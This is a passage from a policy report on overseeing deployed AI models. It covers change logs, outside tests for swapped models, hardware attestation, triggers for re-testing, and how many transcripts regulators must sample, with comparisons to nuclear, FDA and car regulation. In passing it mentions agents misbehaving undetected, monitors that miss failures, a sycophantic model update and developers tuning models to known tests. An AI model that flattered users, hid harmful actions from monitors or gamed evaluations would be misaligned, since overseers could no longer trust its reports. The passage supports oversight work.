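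Dated change logs help explain why a result no longer holds. When complaints about Claude rose in August 2025, Anthropic could not readily connect them to its recent changes, including one that had made a routing fault much worse. But a log is only the company's own account of what it changed and when. The lack of an entry doesn't prove that nothing changed, since the company may have left the change out or thought it harmless.

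Ferrario and Hatherley argue in *Update Opacity* (2026) that telling users about every change would overload them, while telling them nothing would undermine their grounds for relying on the system. A regulator can avoid that choice by having developers keep a complete log, available on request, and publish only the significant entries.

### Detecting a changed or swapped model from outside

Outside tests can catch changes that a company does not report. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at its least random setting it picks the most likely one. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks.

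The researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then regularly collect three new answers per prompt and compare them with the recorded ones. In laboratory trials, the method detected even a single step of further training fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

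The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public log, where the company had recorded redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. But most of the services were inexpensive, and in a related survey the method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, so it may not work for every flagship model.

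A positive result shows that something has changed since monitoring began. The cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware. The test does not show whether the change affects safety, or whether the first version monitored was the one in the developer's report.

To check whether a service still runs the reported model, the tester needs a reference copy of that model. One method compares a large batch of the service's answers with answers from the reference. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this method flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models. A flag does not prove a swap. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also alter answers through undocumented settings, such as default system prompts. Its method looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give, because settings tend to shift all the answers,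 while a partial swap leaves a few odd ones.

A test that finds no change is even weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that trained text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling quantized models from the originals. Comparing batches of answers also failed when only 20% came from the quantized version. Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of requests at its peak, so a similar test might well have missed it. A dishonest company could also recognise questions from a known benchmark and send them to the genuine model.

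The probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence of whether it has changed than its text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities can reveal a single step of further training. But many companies withhold them, and Cai and colleagues note that outsiders have no reference copy of a proprietary model. Regulators could create a reference by recording the model's answers and probabilities while they have access to the evaluated snapshot. They could later query the public service from ordinary accounts, so that the company could not easily recognise the test.

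### Proof from secure hardware

The strongest evidence would come from *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that can issue a signed statement of what is running inside them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in such an environment and publishing the signed results in a register. Users could then check that they are interacting with the model that passed. The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1.

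Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin answering. Ansari estimates that major services could adopt the hardware within two or three years. None of the four he studied (AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offered it for answers through their model APIs. Three had tools for reporting evaluation results, but none signed the results cryptographically. Purely mathematical proofs, which would not require trust in the chip maker, are still far too slow for large models.

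A signed statement can prove that particular weights and software produced a result, provided the hardware is sound. It covers the system prompt and filters only if the company includes them in what the hardware checks. It does not show whether the tests were good. Signing every test result for OpenAI's April 2025 update would not have made the model less sycophantic.

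## Which changes after release should require new tests and a new report

A developer may edit a model's system prompt or adjust its filters many times between major releases. Repeating every safety test after each change would leave the developer little time for other work. The regulator therefore has to decide which changes and events should require new tests, a new report or both.

The usual standard is a *material change*, meaning one large enough to undermine the earlier conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. But a developer often can't tell whether a change is material until it runs the tests. A workable trigger for new tests has to be something easier to observe, such as the date, the amount of extra training, a shift in test scores or an incident.

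### What each kind of trigger misses

Fixed reporting dates are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see when a report is late. They also catch slow changes that nobody noticed at the time. But they can miss a change that is made and reversed between two dates. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn in less than a week, so even a monthly report could have missed it.

A trigger based on the size of a change usually counts the computing used for further training. The developer knows that figure in advance and has little room to dispute it. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use this approach to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The indicative threshold is a third of the computing that went into the original model. Abraham and Bucknall object that this kind of threshold applies mainly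 to further training and misses many changes to the system around the model. Changing a system prompt requires no training, and removing a model's safeguards requires very little.

Developers can instead rerun a fixed set of tests and report when the scores shift. This catches changes from any cause, including accidents, but only in behaviour the tests measure. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so their scores would not have triggered a report.

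Scores also move by chance. Suppose a developer asks a model the same 1,000 dangerous questions every week and the model refuses about 95% of them. Even if the model hasn't changed, about one in 20 comparisons between two runs will show a difference of 1.9 percentage points or more. If the regulator set the trigger at that difference, a developer running 20 such tests would have about one false alarm a week. A wider margin would reduce false alarms but miss larger real changes.

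Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, but somebody may already have been harmed, and an incident can prompt new tests only if the developer hears about it. Other events matter even when the model stays the same. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, an old low score may no longer be reassuring, but a rule based only on changes to the model would not require new tests.

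### How the EU Code combines them

The European Commission's Code uses all of these triggers, in two stages. In the first, set out in Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose when to run these evaluations and can set those points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model uses to answer, or what it can act on. They must describe and justify their choices in the safety framework they give the AI Office.

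These quick checks need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the checks, incidents or monitoring after release raise concerns, the signatory broadens its assessment or starts a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The second stage is a new report. Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their argument that the risks are acceptable. It gives five examples:

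- One of the conditions that the signatory itself listed as invalidating the argument has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
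- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or evaluation methods have improved materially.

This list covers much more than retraining. OpenAI's "dots", the always-on agents that run on Astra, could qualify under the third example because they are a new use of an existing model. Under the fourth, a serious incident with one developer's agents may be a reason for a rival with a similar model to review its own report. Signatories to the Code are expected to watch for such cases in sources including the press, research papers and incident databases.

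When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish the full assessment and the report before making the change available. If the update is needed for another reason, such as an incident, the Code only requires the signatory to finish within a reasonable time. Even for a deliberate change, the AI Office might not see the updated report until after users have the new version, because the signatory has five business days to send the report once it is confirmed.

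Under the Code, a developer must finish the new assessment and report before releasing a change, but only if it has recognised that the change matters. For example, OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o didn't undermine any argument about systemic risk, and released it without a new report. The Code would be stronger if it required a new assessment for certain changes, such as a new kind of training signal, regardless of what the developer expected.

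Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to update the report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They may skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last one, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

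The exception for unchanged models partly defeats the purpose of a fixed date, which is to catch changes the developer has missed. A signatory should at least have to rerun its main tests before relying on that exception. The exception for an upcoming release is reasonable if the new model arrives on time, but the Code does not say what happens if the launch is delayed. The six-month rule also stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the company's most capable, though customers may keep using it for years.

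Signatories must also review the safety framework itself at least once every 12 months, including any occasions when they did not follow it. A developer that skipped one of its own quick checks should therefore find and record the lapse within about a year. That is slow, but it gives the AI Office a specific record to request.

### Replacing "material" with measurable changes

Abraham and Bucknall think that words such as "material" and "substantial" leave developers too much discretion. They propose three triggers, each with a different consequence:

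| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability that was absent before | Evaluate the model fully again, and possibly reconsider which company is legally responsible for it |
| Drift | A large enough shift in the general pattern of answers to many fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
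| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search sources, routing, tools, computing per answer, or the way the system splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most useful addition, because the developer always knows when it has edited a system prompt and need not judge whether the edit matters. It would have covered the instruction that limited Claude Code's answers to 100 words, which wrongly appeared harmless in Anthropic's first tests. It would not have covered Anthropic's routing fault while the company was unaware of it. Only a drift test might have found that fault, though probably not while it affected less than 1% of requests.

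The paper calls its numerical thresholds illustrative but gives no numbers, and it doesn't say how long the reporting period should be. Those are the hardest parts to settle. A regulator could start by having developers run each test several times on an unchanged model, then set the margin just above the chance differences between runs. For the most dangerous abilities, the regulator may prefer to accept some false alarms.

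Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could tune their models to a known set of tests while behaviour the tests don't cover changed. Changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, would reduce the problem without removing it. They also expect companies to resist, since firm thresholds cost money, expose them to audits and make it harder to change a product quietly. They designed their proposal for models that companies run on their own servers. It fits models with published weights less well, because anyone who downloads one can alter it.

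### Models that only the company uses

Models often change fastest before public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision tree for reports to regulators about these models. The tree is meant to work under the Californian and New York laws and the EU Code.

The developer first asks whether the system poses a higher risk than any it has released publicly. The risk might be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out, such as training it to reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Adding a single tool, fixing a bug or editing a system prompt does not by itself bring a system into scope.

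If the system is in scope, the developer checks whether its previous safety argument still holds. The guide breaks that argument into means, motive and opportunity, and applies all three to both the AI model and any employee who might misuse it. Means is the ability to cause harm undetected, motive is the inclination to do so, and opportunity is the access and monitoring gaps that would allow it. If the risk from any of these has risen, or if a significant unforeseen incident has occurred, the developer sends an update within 14 days. The update is comprehensive if the argument has largely failed, and covers only the affected factors if part of the argument still holds. A developer with no earlier argument has to write one.

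If the old argument still holds, the developer checks whether three months have passed since its last report. If so, it sends a quarterly report, which may closely resemble the previous one. Delaney and colleagues include this step because companies constantly adjust internal models, and many small changes can add up to a much riskier system. They also let developers cite recent expensive studies that are still valid instead of repeating them.

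The 14-day limit could get reports to regulators weeks earlier. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. If the limit had run from the first internal use, a regulator would have had a report by March 10, four weeks before the announcement. Under California's default schedule, a summary could have arrived as late as May.

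Two weeks is still a long time for a model with access to a company's training systems, and the regulator would learn of the risk only after the company had accepted it. The guide also counts expanded access as part of internal use, but none of its three examples of higher risk for the first question covers a public model that gains new permissions inside the company. Regulators should add that case to the examples.

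### Anthropic's move from compute to regular reports

Anthropic has tried several triggers for new tests in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

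In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This account comes from a single company that benefits from testing less often, but it is rare evidence from a developer that tried a frequent schedule. It suggests that regulators should keep frequent checks quick and leave more time between thorough ones.

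Under the revised trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a quick assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its gains on automated tests in risky fields were equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. A senior official could order a comprehensive assessment at any time, but otherwise a model below the standard needed no further testing.

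Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that trigger. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering the risks of all its public models and some internal ones. Each report describes the risks as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists it as the current version.

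Anthropic also commits to publishing an analysis outside the regular cycle in two cases: when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It generally reports changes to safeguards in the next Risk Report, which could be up to six months later. A regulator would want to hear sooner if a company had weakened a filter.

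The new rule mainly governs when Anthropic has to publish, rather than when it has to test, as the old one did. The new schedule covers the company's risks as a whole, including how well its safeguards work, which a compute threshold never did. But the word "significantly" has replaced a numerical threshold, and the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, so a slow internal decision delays the report without breaking the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, refers to one system only as "Model 2". A regulator would need to know which snapshot that was.

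*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, repeats one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, Anthropic had to adopt very costly protections or even pause if a model crossed a danger threshold, which gave it a reason not to declare that one had. Williams and Freund see value in the new reports but note that the company still largely assesses itself. If a regulator's trigger leads only to more testing and a report, a developer has less to gain from denying that it has occurred. The regulator can then decide separately whether to restrict the model.

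### Changes to nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation has long dealt with a similar problem. A power company cannot ask permission every time it replaces a valve, but a series of poorly judged replacements could invalidate the analysis on which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the plant. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) covers the rule that sets out which changes a company may make without prior approval.

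The company compares each proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. Under the rule (published online in the eCFR, the US government's collection of federal regulations), the company must first obtain a licence amendment if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident evaluated in the report or in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. Other criteria cover more serious consequences, new kinds of accident and departures from the evaluation methods used in the original analysis.

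If a change meets none of the criteria and does not affect the technical specifications in the licence, the company may make it without approval, but must keep a written evaluation of why the change did not need approval. According to NRC inspection guidance (2001), the company must also send the NRC brief descriptions of these changes, with summaries of the evaluations, at least once every 24 months.

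The NRC revised the rule partly because it found in the 1990s that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had operated in ways that its safety analysis did not describe. The NRC (1997) reviewed the rule alongside the lessons from Millstone, since both concerned what safety analysis reports contained and how companies controlled changes. The revised rule (NRC, 1999) made explicit that companies could accept minimal increases in risk without prior approval. The older wording could be read to require approval for any increase, however small.

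Companies can still misjudge a change. Southern California Edison concluded under the rule that replacing the steam generators at its San Onofre plant did not itself require a licence amendment, and it installed redesigned ones in 2010 and 2011. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspections found unexpected wear in many others, and the company closed the plant permanently the following year. An NRC review beforehand might not have found the flaw, but the company had decided whether that review would happen.

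AI regulators could adopt the requirement that developers give a written reason even when they decide that a change needs no new report. Writing the reason takes little time and gives inspectors something to check if the decision turns out badly. Regulators could also copy the criterion on evaluation methods, which would require OpenAI to get the regulator's agreement before retiring the two biological tests it may drop.

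The phrase "minimal increase" is harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but nobody can yet calculate how much giving a model a new tool raises the chance of a catastrophe. The AI equivalent would have to refer to agreed test scores and a list of permissions. Two years between summaries would also be much too long for products that change every few weeks.

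### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA has a procedure for software whose maker expects to keep improving it. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker of a medical device describe future changes when it first seeks authorisation. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later.

In a plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, including the results it must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of strokes in a separate set of scans. If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it, the maker can release those versions without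 a new application. It documents each change in its own quality records. The plan does not cover versions that fail the test or other kinds of change.

AI developers could file similar plans with their first reports. A plan might allow monthly retraining on new examples of helpful answers, provided that refusals of dangerous requests did not fall and scores on biological tests did not rise by more than agreed margins. This would spare developers and regulators a full report each month. Plans would also catch some changes that tests miss. For example, if OpenAI's plan had listed only the existing training signals, its sycophantic update would have fallen outside the plan and required further review, regardless of its test scores.

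The comparison has limits. The maker of a stroke detector can test most of what matters because the device has one intended use, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and retraining it for one can affect others. Developers would also have an incentive to write plans broad enough to cover every change. The FDA can refuse to authorise a vague plan, whereas the AI Office does not approve models or their reports before release. The AI Office would need a way to reject a plan, or at least to declare that it does not accept one as a reason for not updating a report.

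### When software gained authority after its assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a safety assessment does not keep up with a design. Its MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It was originally designed to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees per activation. It could activate repeatedly, and a false reading from a single sensor could set it off. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

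The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the revision to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

Boeing changed how much its MCAS flight-control software could do, and when, but kept its name and basic purpose. The closest equivalent in AI is giving an existing model permission to spend money, run for days without supervision or alter other software. The model's weights and its scores on older tests could stay the same. New permissions alone should therefore require a new report and new tests, run under those permissions.

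Some people at the FAA knew about Boeing's change, but not everyone whose decisions depended on the earlier version did. A developer's update should therefore identify which claims in the original report it affects, so that the regulator can send it to whoever relied on them. A general changelog would leave the reader to work out the connection.

### Putting the triggers together

A regulator could combine these approaches by matching the amount of work to the kind of change. The table shows one way to do this. The developer would always compare scores with those of the last fully tested snapshot, so that a series of small declines would be noticed.

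| Change or event | Tests | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions, filters or routing, with no clear shift in quick tests | Quick tests only | A summary every three months; the full log and written reasons on request |
| Scores that move beyond an agreed margin | Full tests for the risks affected | A targeted report before the change goes live |
| New tools, permissions or memory, or more computing per answer | Tests with the new features switched on | A targeted report before the change goes live |
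| Further training within an accepted plan | The tests in the plan | Results in the next regular report |
| Further training outside a plan | A full assessment | An updated report before the change goes live |
| A retired or altered test | The old and new tests side by side | Both results and the reasons, before the old test ends |
| An incident or outside discovery that undermines a safety claim | New tests of that claim | A targeted report within 14 days |
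| No known change | The main tests again | A short report every six months |

The third row will cause the most disputes, because companies add minor tools all the time. Delaney and colleagues exclude individual new tools for that reason. A regulator could limit the row to tools that let a model act on outside systems, spend money or run code. A new calculator or weather service would then only need to be logged.

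### Urgent safety fixes

The most serious practical objection to triggers is that they could delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed to finish a full assessment before withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, that version would have stayed in use longer.

If every release requires a new report, developers will tend to save up ordinary improvements and release them together, which makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o already combined several changes in this way.

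Under the EU Code, a signatory has to finish its assessment before release only when a change calls for an updated report. A fix that simply lowers a risk will seldom undermine the argument that risks are acceptable, so the Code should seldom delay one. But Measure 7.6 has no express exception for emergencies, and a company's lawyers may hesitate over a fix with uncertain side effects. For example, a new filter against hacking requests might also stop security staff from using the model to repair their own systems.

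A better rule would let developers act first and report afterwards, as US nuclear regulation already does in emergencies. Plant operators may depart from their licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly protect it as well. They must notify the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour. An AI developer could similarly notify the regulator within a day of an urgent fix, describe the change, and send test results within the 14 days that Delaney and colleagues propose for other updates.

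The exception needs limits, or companies will describe ordinary updates as safety fixes. It could cover steps that only restrict a model, such as switching off a tool, tightening a filter, or returning to a snapshot the developer has already tested. The developer should notify the regulator even when it returns to an old snapshot, because that version may lack later fixes. Retraining should not qualify, because it can change behaviour unrelated to the fault it is meant to correct. The developer can usually contain the danger by restricting the model while retraining and testing it.

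## How large a sample must be and who should draw it

Even with well-chosen triggers, most transcripts will stay on the developer's servers, and the regulator's staff will read only some of them. The number they need to read depends mainly on how rare a failure they want to find. A *failure* is any transcript that ought to worry the regulator, such as one in which the model deleted a user's data without asking.

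### The chance of seeing a failure

If a share p of all transcripts contain a failure, one random transcript is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random transcripts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for samples of different sizes.

| Failure rate | Chance with 5 transcripts | With 50 | With 300 | With 3,000 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
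|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 95% | over 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% | 29,956 |

For rare failures, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer as the last column. The total number of transcripts hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of them, so a regulator learns about as much from 300 transcripts of a test with 50,000 runs as from 300 transcripts of one with five million.

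The EU Code's minimum of five transcripts per evaluation is enough to show what the model was asked to do, which tools it had and whether the grading makes sense. Five transcripts also reveal faults that affect much of the test. If a software error had ended half of the runs early, the sample would include at least one of those runs 97% of the time.

Five transcripts are nearly useless for estimating how often a model fails. If none of the five shows a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one does, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Measuring a 5% failure rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 transcripts.

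The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the European Commission left the number open. For an important evaluation, 300 would be a reasonable default. One reader would need 25 hours to read them at five minutes each. Forty such evaluations would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, so the office would have to choose which evaluations to read this closely.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every failure. A reader who misses one failure in five needs about 375 transcripts, instead of 299, to have the same chance of noticing a problem that occurs in 1% of transcripts.

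### Checking an automated monitor

OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 coding runs as severe. If the regulator read a random 300 of the other runs and found nothing wrong, it could be fairly confident that the monitor missed severe misbehaviour in no more than about 1% of them. But 1% is more than 540 runs, about 16 times as many as the monitor flagged. The clean sample would rule out that the monitor was badly broken, but it would not confirm that the true number was close to 34.

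If the monitor had missed as many cases as it caught, the regulator would have to read about 4,600 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one it missed. That would take one person nearly ten weeks.

Planting known failures would be cheaper. The regulator could add 100 transcripts of severe misbehaviour to those the monitor checks and count how many it flags. If it flags 90, it probably misses between 5% and 18% of failures of that kind. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the developer writes them.

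### Sampling whole evaluations

A regulator can also pick a few evaluations at random and check each one thoroughly by comparing the reported score with the transcripts and rerunning the grading. Suppose a developer files 40 evaluation records and has misreported three of them. If the regulator inspects eight, it has about a 50% chance of catching at least one misreported record, because the chance of missing all three is 37/40 × 36/39 × 35/38 and so on for eight terms.

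The regulator would need to inspect 25 of the 40 records to raise that chance to 95%. If the developer had misreported only one record, inspecting eight would catch it 20% of the time, and the regulator would need to inspect 38 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

An even chance of being caught may still be enough to deter a developer that cares about its reputation. At those odds, a company that misreported three of 40 records at each of four releases would have only about a one in 16 chance of escaping detection every time. But random inspection is a poor way to protect the public from one false result on a biological weapons test. The regulator should always check the few records that matter most and sample from the rest.

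### When to sample some groups more heavily

The same reasoning applies to transcripts. If the regulator knows which kinds of transcripts are likely to contain failures, it can sample more of those and find many more failures with the same amount of reading. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*.

Suppose a coding test produces 50,000 transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag, and 40 of them contain failures. In 2,000 of the runs, the model had permission to delete files or send data outside the company, and 30 of the 40 failures occurred in those runs. A random sample of 500 from all 50,000 transcripts has about a 33% chance of including at least one failure. If the regulator instead randomly samples 400 from the 2,000 riskier runs and 100 from the rest, the chance exceeds 99%.

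To estimate the overall failure rate, the regulator then has to correct for the uneven sampling by counting each transcript from the risky group as five and each one from the rest as 480. If it pooled the two groups without these weights, the model would look far worse than it is.

Good candidates for heavier sampling include runs that the monitor scored just below its warning threshold, runs where the model had powerful tools, and runs in languages or settings where the monitor has barely been tested. The regulator should still read some transcripts from every group, because its guess about where failures occur may be wrong. It should not announce before the test which groups it will sample more heavily, since a developer could then take special care with only those.

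### Why related transcripts count for less

The formula assumes that the transcripts are independent of each other. This is often untrue in AI evaluations, because evaluators run the same question many times or build several tasks from the same material.

Suppose OpenAI ran each of its 322 virology questions ten times and the regulator read all ten runs for 30 of the questions, or 300 transcripts. If the ten runs of a question always succeed or fail together, the regulator has only 30 independent results. Its chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of questions is then 26%, rather than the 95% that 300 independent results would give.

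Runs of the same question are usually similar but not identical, so statisticians divide the number of transcripts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per question and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per question and r at 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 transcripts give as much information as about 55 independent ones.

The regulator can avoid most of this loss by picking questions at random and reading one run of each. For Astra's coding simulation, it could pick employees' sessions first and then one task from each. Reading several runs of the same question is still useful for checking how consistent the model is.

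The cancer researchers preferred to sample whole hospitals, which brings a similar loss because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. A regulator has less reason to accept that loss, since a computer can pick transcripts from anywhere in the test.

### Why sampling will not find rare catastrophes

Some failures are so harmful that one in 100,000 transcripts would be too many. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare, the regulator would need about 300,000 random transcripts, several times as many as OpenAI's whole coding simulation produced.

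Even reading all 54,218 runs and finding no severe misbehaviour would not rule out a true rate of about one in 18,000. At that rate, a service handling a million similar tasks daily would average more than 50 severe failures a day.

Random sampling suits failures that are fairly common and individually tolerable, such as refusing harmless questions or grading answers wrongly. Evaluators have to search deliberately for catastrophic failures, for example by attacking the safeguards or building situations designed to elicit misbehavior. The regulator can also use random samples to check that the developer's graders apply the word "severe" correctly.

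### China's sample sizes and pass rates

China has gone further than the EU or the American states in putting sample sizes into AI rules. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The standard mainly covers generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process companies use to file those services with the authorities.

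The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. An answer passes if it contains none of them. The main text sets the 90% pass rate for answers, and an appendix of reference methods gives the sample sizes.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum random sample | Required result |
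|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or software classifier | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by keyword or software classifier | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
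| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The samples are large enough for the standard's purpose. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error around a 90% pass rate is about 1.9 percentage points either way. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% has about a 3% chance of passing the manual check, while one at 92% has about a 99% chance. The refusal test is less precise. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, two points below the requirement, still passes about one time in ten.

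The sample of 4,000 training items gives a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points. The 10% rule for automated checks is harder to justify, because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the number of items sampled, not their share of the total. For a very large dataset, 10% is far more than is needed to estimate a rate, and the classifier's mistakes will cause more error than random sampling. A classifier that misses half of the unacceptable items would pass a dataset in which 4% are unacceptable, although the limit is 2%.

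The pass rates are a bigger problem than the sample sizes, because a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, and the standard sets no separate pass rate for each risk. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. A random draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of the 50 on a given risk. A service could therefore fail every question on three such risks, possibly including the promotion of terrorism, and still score about 92.5% if its other answers were acceptable.

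A 90% pass rate may work for discriminatory remarks or unhelpful medical answers, but it would make no sense for dangerous actions by AI agents. If a regulator applied it to Astra's coding simulation, OpenAI could have passed with more than 5,400 severe flags.

The Chinese standard requires a person to review every training example that companies label to make a model's answers safer. For examples labeled to teach the model useful skills, companies must check a sample from each batch and discard the whole batch if they find illegal or harmful content. E19 separates serious from routine data in much the same way.

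The company being assessed controls much of this process. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), an early version of the rules, let providers carry out the assessment themselves or hire a third party, then submit the results with their filing. The 2025 standard also applies to providers and serves as a reference for authorities and outside assessors. If a provider fills its own question bank with easy questions, it can draw 1,000 of them at random and still get a flattering score. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, so the model could learn the answers before it is tested. Monthly updates to the banks reduce this risk, but a regulator would do better to add questions the provider has never seen.

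### Testing cars after they reach the road

Vehicle regulators have long sampled vehicles already on the road, because a car that meets pollution limits at the factory may exceed them after years of driving. Their rules also show how to write a sampling requirement into law.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011) requires manufacturers of heavy-vehicle engines to test each engine family within 18 months of the first registration of a vehicle that uses it, and at least every two years after that. Each sample must include at least three engines. The regulation designs the sampling so that a group in which 20% of the engines are defective should pass 90% of the time, which protects manufacturers from failing because of one or two unlucky picks.

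An AI regulator could copy the practice of stating the error rate. It could require enough transcripts to give a 95% chance of seeing any failure that occurs in 1% of runs, instead of asking for a "sufficiently large number." Developers could then work out how many transcripts they need, including the extra ones needed when runs are related.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), a draft for cars and vans, describes a sequential sampling method. The tester starts with three vehicles from the same family. If all three meet the limit, the family passes, and if all three exceed it, the family fails. Otherwise the tester adds vehicles one at a time, up to ten, and consults a chart after each. This method requires fewer tests when the result is clear early.

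Ten vehicles are too few to detect occasional faults. According to the chart, a family passes if five of ten vehicles exceed the limit. A family would pass about 97% of the time if 20% of its vehicles exceeded the limit, and about 55% of the time if half did. The draft partly makes up for this by failing the whole family if one vehicle reaches 2.5 times the limit or two reach 1.3 times.

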